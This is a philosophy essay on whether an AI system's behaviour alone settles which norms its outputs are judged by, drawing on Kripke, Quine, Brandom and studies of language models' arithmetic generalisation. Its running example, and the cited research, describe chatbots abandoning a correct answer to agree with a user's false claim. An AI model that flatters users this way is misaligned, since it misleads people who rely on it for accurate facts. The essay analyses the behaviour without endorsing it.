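# Can behaviour alone fix which norms an AI system's outputs should be read by?

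## What it means to read outputs by a norm

People often assess AI outputs when they describe them. They call one answer mistaken and another dishonest, or say that a summary succeeded. Each of these judgments relies on a norm, a standard for what counts as correct, whether or not the output meets it. Philosophers of language and mind have asked for decades whether an observer who knows only a person's conduct could work out the norms, beliefs and goals behind it. For AI systems, the question is whether behaviour alone determines the norm by which to read it, or whether the interpreter has to supply one.

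In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot when a bridge opened. The chatbot answers 1932, which is true. The user insists on 1934, and the chatbot replies that the user is right. This second reply is an error by the standard "say what is true" but a success by the standard "say what the user accepts". By the standard "play an agreeable character", the reply's truth is not at issue, just as an actor playing a flatterer makes no mistake when the character agrees to something false.

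The first reply fits all of these standards. The date was true, and a user who had not yet expressed an opinion would probably accept it, since most people who ask for a date accept the one in reference books. An agreeable character would also answer a plain question. A thousand more such exchanges with users who raised no objection would not show which standard applies. Even the second reply is weaker evidence than it seems, because a speaker who holds to the truth can still give in under pressure. Giving in once disproves the claim that the speaker always tells the truth, but the norm of truthfulness can still apply to them.

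Real chatbots also do this, and researchers call it sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat models dropped a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of items after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", depending on the model and the wording. Naming an alternative answer, as the bridge user does, usually sways a model more than expressing doubt alone.

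The word "sycophancy" implies that the model should have kept to the truth. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), that standard comes from the researchers, not from the models' outputs. Each model had to answer Yes, No or Uncertain. The researchers coded a Yes or No as correct if it matched a ground-truth answer, and they gave "Uncertain" its own category, so a model that retreated from a correct answer into uncertainty did not count as having agreed with the user. This scheme is reasonable for studying factual reliability, but a firm that cared only about customer satisfaction would score the same transcripts differently.

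Something similar holds for "hallucination", the usual word for a model's fabrications. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, even though it is true of the actual world. The paper proposes that every use of the term assumes a reference picture of what is true, a view of what information the model could observe, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources.

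### How a language model produces text

The chatbot in the example is a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its calculations use a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To write a reply, the software around the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different replies. The intermediate values that the model computes on each run are its activations.

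Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues any text it receives in the manner of its sources, whether or not the continuation is true. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on sample conversations, then rewarding replies that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks, such as those for arithmetic or code. Many models also learn to write out some reasoning before they answer. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the input text varies, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

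A model's tendency to cave in to users could arise at more than one of these stages. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work that traces sycophancy partly to raters who reward agreement. But the studies collected in *Locating Sycophancy* are mixed. In one, small base models, which had not yet been trained on ratings, abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged without any argument. Another found that caving in increases mainly at the preference stage.

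### Accord, assessment and following

Acting in accord with a norm, being subject to it and following it are three different things. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2008) distinguishes them with everyday cases in *Epistemic Rules*. Any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules (the next section discusses the consequences), and it would be absurd to say that someone follows them all. A person can also follow a rule but fail to act in accord with it, by misjudging the circumstances or making a mistake in carrying it out.

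A person can be subject to a norm without following a rule. Boghossian describes Nora, who bets all her money at roulette on a hunch that 36 will come up. She follows no rule in doing so, yet others can fairly criticise her belief as irrational. In a second example, Peter throws away a charity's envelope unopened. He has no policy of doing that, but moral norms still apply to what he did.

Following a rule takes more than acting in line with it. Suppose someone answers an email the moment it arrives. He follows the rule "answer at once" only if he has somehow accepted that rule and his acceptance is his reason for replying. If a malicious scientist had programmed his brain to answer every email, he would send the same replies without following the rule, though one might say that his brain was following it. Boghossian allows a weaker notion of following for such cases. A calculator follows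 the rule for addition in the sense that its having "internalized" the rule explains its answers, although it does not act for reasons. With this weaker notion, one can ask which norm, if any, helps explain a chatbot's outputs without first deciding whether chatbots have reasons for anything.

What it takes to be subject to a norm is disputed, partly because the phrase can mean either that an output can be assessed by the norm or that whatever produced it is bound by the norm. A thermometer's reading can be wrong, but nobody supposes that the thermometer has failed in a duty. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) surveys conditions that might make a speaker subject to the norms of assertion: the speaker understands them, commits itself to them, or, on a proposal by Butlin and Viebahn, can be sanctioned for departing from them by those it deals with. The paper also discusses a thermometer with a button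 that people press when the reading is off. This device can be corrected in a sense, but it still seems odd to say that it asserts anything or that anyone can sanction it.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that AI systems are not governed by the norms their outputs express, and compares them to a recording played in court. A recording and a witness may produce identical words, but only the witness is governed by the norms those words express. The comparison shows that identical outputs can differ in whether norms govern them. It is less clear that a chatbot is like the recording, because a chatbot's output, unlike a recording's, depends on what counsel asks.

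Most philosophers accept that meaningful words have conditions of correct application, so that "blue" applies correctly to some things and not to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a long argument over whether such conditions also prescribe anything. Saying that the chatbot ought to have stuck to 1932 is a further claim, beyond classifying its reply of "1934" as incorrect.

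### Beliefs, goals and standards

An interpretation assigns meanings, beliefs, goals or standards to a system. In the bridge case, the meanings seem easy to assign, since "the user is right" expresses assent to 1934. Beliefs, goals and standards are harder, and it matters which of the four an interpreter is assigning. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a programme for identifying such attitudes from a system's workings. He points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. He adds that we can use this distinction without settling whether machines have minds. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

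Whether a reply is mistaken or dishonest depends on what the chatbot believed. If the user's insistence led it to take 1934 for the true date, the second reply was a mistake. If it still took 1932 for the true date and said otherwise, the reply looks more like a lie. These cases are hard to tell apart from outputs alone, because a loosely held belief and a strong pull towards agreement can produce the same change of answer. *Locating Sycophancy* points out that the rate at which a model changes its answers reflects both how much the user's suggestion influences it and how firm the answer was to begin with. A released model may therefore change its answers less often than the base model it came from, even if the user's suggestions influence it just as much.

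A system's goal, which is what it works towards, also differs from the standard its performance is subject to. A chatbot whose only goal was to please could still be subject to the standard of truth, just as Nora is subject to standards of evidence that play no part in her betting. The word "success" is therefore ambiguous, because an output can achieve the system's goal but fail the standard its users hold it to.

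### What counts as behaviour

An interpreter of the bridge exchange might draw on four bodies of evidence. "Behaviour alone" can be read narrowly, to cover only the outputs the system has produced, or widely, to cover every output it is disposed to produce in any circumstances.

| Body of evidence | In the bridge example | "Behaviour alone", narrow | "Behaviour alone", wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outputs, with the inputs that drew them | The two replies and the user's messages | Yes | Yes |
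| All dispositions to output | What the chatbot would reply if the user insisted on 1936, or said that a safety inspection hung on the date | No | Yes |
| Internal states | The weights, and the activations during each reply | No | No |
| History and social setting | The training text, the raters' preferences, the developer's purpose, the way people use dates | No | No |

The wide reading is an idealisation, since nobody can try every prompt, but it is less remote for language models than for people. Researchers can rerun the same model from the same starting point and change a single word of what the user says, which no one can do with a witness. The gap between the readings also matters for the courtroom comparison. *Agency and Architectural Limits* answers the objection that AI behaviour is indistinguishable from an agent's by arguing that the resemblance breaks down in novel contexts,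 under adversarial pressure and where objectives conflict. This is an appeal to dispositions, so on the paper's own account the difference between an AI system and an agent would show in behaviour widely understood, even if not in any one transcript.

Even the complete set of a system's dispositions does not fix its internal states, because two systems could give the same reply to every possible prompt but compute it differently. Philosophers disagree about whether such differences matter. Donald Davidson, whose "radical interpretation" starts with no prior knowledge of what the subject means or believes, confined the interpreter to behaviour. David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the subject. Chalmers proposes a version for computers that starts from the computational facts, in which he includes a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history,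 and relevant facts about its environment. The history and the facts about the environment include some of the fourth body of evidence.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When evidence fits several interpretations, it underdetermines which is true, but one of them may still be true, and more evidence might help identify it. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports an example. When models had too little room to finish reasoning, giving in to a wrong user and correcting their own errors behaved like two outcomes of a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppressed the other. With room for full replies, the two no longer behaved this way, and self-correction was the larger effect. The longer replies went some way towards settling whether the two were a single tendency, which the short replies had left open.

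Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact makes any one of the interpretations the true one. W. V. O. Quine claimed this about translation. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that translation is merely underdetermined, as every scientific theory is, and that nobody concludes from the underdetermination of physics that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that, on Quine's view, rival translations would remain open even to someone who had settled on a total theory of the world, and with it all the physical facts.

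Quine held that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what overt behaviour reveals, so where behaviour left a question about meaning open, he could conclude that there was no fact to settle it. Someone who thinks that a chatbot's activations or training also bear on what it means or aims at can agree that behaviour leaves the bridge example open, but still hold that the example has an answer.

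### The interpreter's own norms

"The interpreter must presuppose her own norms" can be a claim about method. To read "the user is right" as giving up the date 1932, she has to assume that the chatbot is not maintaining both dates for the same opening. She demands consistency of the chatbot before she has learned anything about it in particular. Philosophers call the general policy of taking a subject to be largely right and rational the principle of charity.

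It can also be a claim about projection, in which the interpreter reads her own values and opinions into the system. If she wrongly believes that the bridge opened in 1934, she will see the same two replies as a mistake followed by a correction. An interpreter can easily slip from method into projection. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Quine's translator treats the speaker as a rational person who, like her, believes that there are rabbits and not only rabbit-parts. The shared belief about rabbits is a separate assumption from rationality.

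Even careful readers might project norms onto outputs. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog essay on the philosopher Robert Brandom, considers what follows if no amount of behaviour or disposition fully determines a norm. One option is to suppose that norms exist independently of anyone's practice. Another is to accept that the content of an attributed norm is always relative to the background practices of whoever attributes it. The essay suggests a middle position, in which practice may narrow the candidates enough for talk of norms to be useful without ever reducing them to one.

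Endorsing a norm is a separate matter from both method and projection. Boghossian notes that people follow bad rules. A gambler who bets on black after a long run of reds may be following the gambler's fallacy, which explains his bet without justifying it. Similarly, a reviewer could conclude that the chatbot follows the rule "say what the user accepts" and count the second reply as a success by that standard, while thinking the standard is terrible for a reference tool. An argument that interpreters need norms of rationality therefore does not settle whether they must approve of the norms they attribute.

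## The gerrymandering objection

Boghossian's point that any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules is the core of an argument against reading norms off behaviour. The philosopher Robert Brandom calls it the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral districts in strange shapes to get a chosen result. An interpreter who may draw the boundaries of a rule anywhere can make past conduct fit almost any verdict on the next case. The argument runs as follows:

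1. A norm sorts new cases, as well as old ones, into correct and incorrect.
2. A finite record of behaviour fits endlessly many rules, which disagree about new cases.
3. So the record does not single out one norm.

Unlike a log of past outputs, a norm covers cases that nobody has tried. "Say what is true", for example, applies to questions that no user has yet asked the chatbot. If a rule fits a finite record, reversing its verdict on any case outside the record produces another rule that fits equally well. When there are infinitely many possible cases, infinitely many rules can be produced this way. A longer finite record eliminates some of them but still leaves infinitely many.

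This construction covers only rules that the behaviour has obeyed. But a speaker can also be subject to a norm that she breaks, so the interpreter's candidates must include rules that the behaviour has broken.

### Quus, grue and the bridge

Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. He described the book's subject as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*), and did not claim to report Wittgenstein exactly.

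Suppose that a woman called Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since nobody has done infinitely many sums.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, in every other case

All of Jones's past sums fit both functions. Plus and quus both give 4 for 2 and 2, and 112 for 56 and 56. But for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If Jones meant quus all along and wants to go on using the word as before, she should answer 5.

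Someone might protest that she is just applying the same rule as before. In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider quotes Kripke, who asks in response what function that was, since he gave himself "only a finite number of examples" in the past.

Kripke grants that the sceptic's suggestion is wild, but he asks what fact about Jones makes it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still cannot find a fact that makes "plus" mean addition, the sceptic concludes that there is none. The gerrymandering objection alone does not establish this indeterminacy, because it shows only that the record underdetermines the norm. The sceptic must also reject every other candidate for what fixes the meaning, including a distinctive experience of meaning addition, a mental picture, and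 a machine inside the speaker whose operations embody addition. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable".

Nelson Goodman had earlier made up a similar predicate, "grue". *Making it Implicit* (Hattiangadi, 2003) quotes his definition, on which "grue" applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. If the time is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but the first implies that an emerald first dug up tomorrow will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

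Goodman asked which predictions the evidence supports, whereas Kripke asked what makes a use of a word correct. Someone could solve Goodman's problem and confidently predict that Jones will say 125. This would not show that 125 is the right answer by the standard she has been using, because she might be about to make a mistake.

We can construct two rules in the same way for the chatbot that first gave 1932 as the date the bridge opened and then accepted the user's 1934. The yielding rule requires the chatbot to give the date in the reference books, but to accept the user's date if the user insists on it. The two-year rule is the same, except that the chatbot should accept the user's date only if it is within two years of the one in the reference books.

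| Case | Yielding rule | Two-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the date (on record) | Say 1932 | Say 1932 |
| The user insists on 1934 (on record) | Accept 1934 | Accept 1934 |
| The user insists on 1936 (next case) | Accept 1936 | Keep to 1932 |

Trying the next case only partly helps. If the chatbot accepts 1936, its reply doesn't fit the two-year rule, but a four-year rule fits the longer record. An interpreter could also keep the two-year rule as the norm and count the new reply as a breach of it. The two-year rule is also fairly sensible, unlike quus, which no one would seriously propose. Many polite people let a small slip pass and correct a large one.

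### Regularities and explicit rules

Brandom aims the objection at regularism, the view that norms are regularities of behaviour, so that a performance is correct if it continues the earlier pattern. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he replies that there is "simply no such thing as *the* pattern" in past behaviour. Someone has to choose a regularity before they can call the next output irregular. If the chatbot keeps to 1932 when the user says 1936, it departs from the yielding rule but continues the two-year rule.

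Regularism would still appeal to an interpreter who doubts that a chatbot understands any rule. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, quotes Brandom's remark that, if norms were regularities, only the theorist describing the behaviour would need to understand the rule. The speakers would just have to behave regularly. But this reliance on the theorist is also why the view fails, because the behaviour fits many rules and the theorist picks which one to describe it with.

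The obvious alternative is that speakers follow explicit rules, a view Brandom calls regulism. It leads to a regress, which Hattiangadi illustrates with the word "green". Suppose a speaker's rule is to apply "green" to green things. She has to understand this rule, and she could take it to mean that "green" applies to green things examined before tomorrow and to blue things examined later. If only a further rule can show that this reading is wrong, she has to understand that rule too, and so on. Philosophers who make this argument conclude that people must follow at least some rules without consulting another rule about how to apply them. Wittgenstein called this following a rule blindly.

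A developer's written instructions to a chatbot face the same difficulty. Suppose they include "Be truthful", and a user writing a story in which a bridge opened in 1934 asks whether the heroine could have crossed it in 1933. Should the chatbot go by the date in the story or the date in reference books? The developer can add a sentence about fiction, but that sentence will have its own unclear cases. More instructions can settle any particular question the developer thinks of, but words alone cannot supply the understanding needed to apply them.

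Brandom takes from Wittgenstein a dilemma formed by these two failures. Treating norms as explicit rules leads to a regress, and treating them as regularities leads to gerrymandering. He responds by treating norms as implicit in how members of a practice assess one another, but Hattiangadi argues that this account also rests on dispositions and does not escape the gerrymandering objection.

### Adding dispositions

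A natural reply to Kripke's sceptic is to consider what the speaker would do as well as what she has done. On a simple dispositional theory, Jones means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum. This rules out the version of quus that changes at 57, since she would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, whether or not anyone has asked her. An interpreter can likewise rerun the chatbot with a user who insists on 1936.

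Kripke's first objection to this theory is that what anyone can do is limited. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to match plus for every pair of numbers she could handle and to give 5 for every other pair, so that all her dispositions fit both functions.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A fragile glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Jones's disposition to add extends to huge numbers in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian objects that the two cases differ. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass itself, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe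 to add the huge numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

A language model's limit is easier to state. If its vocabulary has V tokens and it can read at most N of them at once, there are V<sup>N</sup> possible inputs of full length, plus the shorter ones. The total is enormous but finite, so quus can still diverge from plus at numbers too long for the model to read. This objection matters much less for the bridge, because a dispute about its opening date fits easily into the model's input. An interpreter could in principle learn how the chatbot would respond in every such dispute.

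Mistakes are a more serious difficulty, because they affect even the cases a speaker can answer. Suppose another speaker, Smith, always forgets to carry, so she answers 19 + 19 with 28. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. If her dispositions determined what she means, she would mean a function that skips the carrying, and 28 would be correct. Jackman describes Kripke's complaint as a contrast between what a speaker *would* have answered and what she *should* have answered.

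Even if researchers ran every possible dispute about the date and found that the chatbot always yields when the user insists, two interpreters could still disagree about which norm applies. One could say that it follows the norm of agreement perfectly, and the other that it is subject to the norm of truth and regularly breaks it. Both accept the same complete list of dispositions, so even behaviour in the widest sense does not settle the question that the two recorded replies left open.

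Brandom concludes that if whatever someone is disposed to do counts as right because they are disposed to do it, there is no distinction between right and wrong. Hattiangadi thinks Brandom dismisses dispositional theories too quickly. A more careful theory can leave out dispositions that show up only when something is interfering with the speaker.

Jared Warren proposed a theory of this kind in 2020. In his account, Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, so she is not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she faces more questions. Warren defines "normal" without referring to what she means, as he must if the theory is to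 explain meaning without assuming it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone with exactly this disposition might mean a quus-like function and be getting the answers wrong. To rule this out, the definition of a normal situation would have to guarantee that she means none of the infinitely many rival functions, and it is hard to see how it could do so without mentioning what she means. A defender of Warren could answer that this begs the question, because on his theory a person with the right disposition simply does mean addition. But that answer assumes the theory is true, and the sceptic has asked for a reason to accept it.

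Idealisation has a further problem with chatbots because there is no settled account of what counts as interference. We can recognise drink and exhaustion as interference before deciding what someone means by "plus", because they impair many human abilities at once. It is unclear whether a user's insistence is interference of this kind or part of ordinary use. If it is interference, the chatbot's normal dispositions favour the true date and its reply about 1934 looks like an error, but if it is ordinary use, the reply is normal. An interpreter who decides this by asking when the chatbot is most reliable has already chosen truth as the standard.

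### Choosing the more natural rule

David Lewis thought that people are right to find quus a strange thing to mean. In a 1983 paper he argued that some properties are more natural than others because their instances resemble one another. Cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding (computing quus) are not, because quus joins two different procedures at an arbitrary point. In his words, "quadding is worse by a disjunction". On one reading of Lewis, a word means whatever the best theory of its use assigns to it, and among meanings that fit the use, more natural ones make for a better theory. On this reading, "plus" means plus rather than quus, and "green" means green rather than grue.

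Lewis also used naturalness in his account of laws of nature, so he did not invent it for this purpose. But Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both properties like green and mathematical functions like addition. Others complain that Lewis's account makes it hard to explain how people know what they mean, since Jones does not compare the naturalness of rival functions to work out what she means by "plus". This complaint has less force against an outside interpreter, who has to infer what the speaker means anyway.

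If Lewis is right about meaning, naturalness gives a standard for the word "plus", by which 125 is correct and 5 is incorrect. But naturalness alone only ranks the candidates. Lewis's further claim, that meaning is whatever the best theory of use assigns, makes the top candidate the standard. Someone who rejects this claim can agree that addition is more natural than quus and still ask why Jones's answers should be judged by addition.

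Norms often have thresholds and exceptions, too. Suppose a tax clerk has only handled small incomes, which are taxed at a tenth, but the law sets a higher rate above a certain income. "Take a tenth" fits all his past work and is more natural than the rule in the statute, but it is the wrong rule for his first large income. Lewis could reply that the clerk intends to apply the statute, and that the best theory would take account of this. But then the statute and the clerk's intention determine which rule he should follow, and neither is part of his record of calculations.

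In the bridge example, naturalness counts against the two-year rule. It is little help in choosing between "say what is true" and "say what the user accepts", because neither has an arbitrary cut-off. Interpreters of chatbots mostly disagree about candidates like these, so a tie-breaker that excludes only artificial rules does not settle the main dispute. An interpreter who relies on a preference for simple explanations to infer a system's goals faces a similar difficulty.

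### Correctness without an "ought"

Kripke also complained that dispositions describe what a speaker will do, while meaning concerns what she should do. Many philosophers have taken this to show that meaning is normative in a strong sense, so that anyone who means addition by "plus" is thereby obliged to answer 125. Daniel Whiting defends a version of this view in which other considerations can override the obligation.

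Anti-normativists such as Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Hattiangadi (from 2006 onwards) reject it. They accept that words have conditions of correct application, but deny that these conditions by themselves imply anything about what anyone ought to say. Many standards work like this. For example, a visitor who fails to meet the height requirement for a fairground ride has not done anything wrong.

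If the anti-normativists are right, a theory of meaning does not have to explain any special obligation, and one of Kripke's objections to dispositions fails. The objections about huge numbers and systematic mistakes remain, because they concern which answers are correct. A theory still has to explain why 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 and 5 is not. The gerrymandering objection also remains, because it needs only a standard that sorts new cases, whether or not anyone has a duty to meet it.

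Some readers of Kripke instead take his demand to be for justification. On Martin Kusch's reading, what Jones means should guide her to an answer and be something she can cite in support of it, so that her answer is not an unjustified guess. Denying that meaning creates obligations does not address this demand. For a chatbot, the question would be whether anything guides its replies in this sense, and a list of replies cannot settle that either.

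Suppose that everyone agrees on what the words in the bridge exchange mean. "The bridge opened in 1934" is then false, and so incorrect in one sense, but that does not settle whether the chatbot's reply is a failure, just as it would not for an actor's line. If anti-normativism is right that meaning alone does not require speakers to say what is true, an interpreter has to find another source for the norm that makes a false reply a bad one.

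### Testing language models with Kripke's challenge

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (October 2026) use Kripke's argument to criticise how researchers test language models. They compare a model's training text to a speaker's finite history of use. A good score on test questions that resemble the training text does not establish that the model has acquired the rule behind them. They therefore test whether models keep to a rule as the cases become less familiar.

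In one set of experiments, several small and medium-sized models were trained to add numbers up to a certain length, usually on 50,000 sums, and then tested on slightly longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model and longest numbers in its training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
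| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit-position aid, 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The digit-position aid marks which column each digit belongs to, but does not specify how to add or carry. It helped the model a great deal. Barman and colleagues take this to support their view, because the aid constrains how to extend the examples in a way that the examples alone did not.

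The Llama result looks a lot like quus, with correct sums up to 15 digits and something else after that. But Kripke's argument makes no prediction about performance, although the paper describes such a collapse as what the plus/quus problem predicts. A model that added perfectly up to a million digits would still fit a quus-like rule that changed at a million and one, and a child who gets every long sum wrong may still mean addition. The table is good evidence that these models did not generalise from short numbers to longer ones, but it doesn't show which rule sets the standard for their answers.

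The researchers set the standard themselves, and they say they chose tasks where they could specify the intended rule independently. Their choice is reasonable, because the people who use these models want addition, but the outputs alone could not have determined it. In these tests, each model always produced its most probable next token, so every prompt had exactly one answer. Each model's answers therefore define a function, and by that standard the model would never make a mistake.

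The tests on word problems measure getting an answer separately from stating a rule. They used 190 problems from ASDiv, a collection of simple arithmetic word problems, all needing only addition or subtraction. Without worked examples, Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90 per cent of the problems but the expected formula for only 64.7 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 87.9 and 56.8 per cent. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because equivalent formulas written differently did not count. Not every model showed the gap. After seeing five worked examples, the tiny SmolLM2-360M gave the right formula more than twice as often as the right number.

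The researchers paired 214 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with new versions that changed the story and quantities but kept the structure. In one, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to give the formula (a − b − c)d and then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent when they solved the new problems directly, but 86.9 and 72 per cent when they had to derive a formula and apply it, so a test of answers alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

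Larger quantities had a stronger effect. When the biggest number in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score for applying its formula fell to 43.5 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still found the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time. Much of this drop is probably due to trouble with long arithmetic, since Qwen3-32B scored about as low, at 45.3 per cent, when it received the same quantities with labels and did not have to use a formula.

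Barman and colleagues also tried giving models the rule explicitly. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to assume they were, read from left to right and change its answer at the first counterexample. This helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. In another test, the prompt gave a procedure for adding column by column, and the model had to write down each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those answers came with a correct set of steps. For 55900 + 40560, it gave the correct total, 96460, although its written steps led to 100000.

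The last result bears on the difference between acting in accord with a rule and following it. The model had the rule for addition in its context, and its answer accords with that rule. But its written steps do not explain the answer, so something else in its workings must. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of which procedure produced it, even when the interpreter knows which procedure the model was supposed to use.

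These models are modest by the standards of October 2026. The word-problem tests covered ten, all with openly available weights and no more than about 70 billion parameters. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning and limited the length of answers, and they acknowledge that tools or closer supervision of the steps might improve the results. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the best current systems. Even a better score would not answer Kripke's sceptic, because it would show only that a model had mastered another finite set of uses. Barman and colleagues make this complaint about earlier tests of rule mastery, but it applies to their own tests too.

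The paper also discusses the solution Kripke offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, in which an extension of a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. A human speaker remains answerable to other people, who can object to the next sum as well as the last one, but a model taking a benchmark is assessed against what the paper calls "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". That record is finite, so it too fits more than one rule for the cases the community has not yet judged.

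## The indeterminacy of translation

Kripke's sceptic questions which rule Jones follows, but he and Jones share a language. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist without that advantage. She sets out to translate the language of a people whom no outsider has met, with no bilingual guide and no related language to help her. She can observe only what reaches the speakers' senses and what they say and do. Quine called this task radical translation.

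### Assent, dissent and "gavagai"

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She can't get much further by just listening. Suppose the language has separate one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People say one thing at a time, so she would never learn that someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". She therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Quine admits that her questions might suggest the answers.

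She also has to find out which responses mean assent. If she often hears "Evet" and "Yok", she can repeat a speaker's own remarks back to him. If he usually responds with "Evet", it probably means "yes". If her later work goes badly, she can revise this guess.

Quine uses these responses to define stimulus meaning. For one speaker at one time, the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence is the class of all stimulations that would prompt him to assent to it. The negative stimulus meaning is the class that would prompt him to dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair. A stimulation is a pattern of light, sound and so on at the senses, up to some maximum duration. Quine used patterns rather than objects such as rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. The definition includes stimulations that would prompt a response even if they never occur,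 so it concerns dispositions.

The match between "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" is only approximate. Suppose a local fly stays close to rabbits, and everyone but the linguist knows it. Seeing such a fly above a movement in the grass would prompt the villagers to assent to "Gavagai", but it would not prompt the linguist to assent to "Rabbit", even if the two sentences mean the same. In *Pursuit of Truth* (Quine 1992), the linguist no longer compares stimulations. She imagines herself in the speaker's position and judges her translations by how smoothly conversation and negotiation go.

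### From sentences to words

With questions like these, the linguist can translate sentences about the scene in front of her. She can also identify a word for "not", because it turns short sentences that speakers accept into ones they reject. To translate the rest of the language, she divides what she hears into recurring pieces, treats them as words and pairs them with English expressions. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a translation manual, which gives an English version of every sentence.

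As a sentence, "Gavagai" translates well as "There's a rabbit". As a word, it could apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life. Anyone who points to one of these also points to the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she needs a translation of "the same as". If she translates some local expression that way, the answers suggest that gavagais are rabbits, but if she translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as", the same answers suggest that they are rabbit stages.

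Quine holds that further adjustments can always make up for such a choice. He concludes that translators could write manuals that are "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another", which he calls the indeterminacy of translation.

The gerrymandering objection differs from Quine's argument because it starts from a finite record that can be continued in more than one way. Plus and quus require different answers from Jones to 68 + 57. Quine gives the linguist all the speakers' dispositions, and so the answer to every question she could put to them. Her rival manuals all fit what the speakers would say in every case, and differ only in how they translate it into English.

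Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares Quine's linguist to an image classifier that learned to label snow "wolf" because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. This is a simpler problem than Quine's, because a photograph of snow without a wolf would expose the error. A much closer problem to Quine's is whether "wolf" applies to wolves or to their undetached parts, which no photograph could show.

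### A proxy function on four objects

Quine also had a general method for producing rival interpretations. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite argument on the subject. The method uses a proxy function, which pairs each object with another object, its proxy, so that no two objects share a proxy. The interpreter then reinterprets every name and predicate at once. A name that stood for an object now stands for its proxy, and a predicate that was true of certain objects is now true of their proxies.

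Suppose that the world contains only two bridges and two years. Northbridge opened in 1932 and Southbridge in 1934. Let the proxy function *f* be:

- *f*(Northbridge) = 1932
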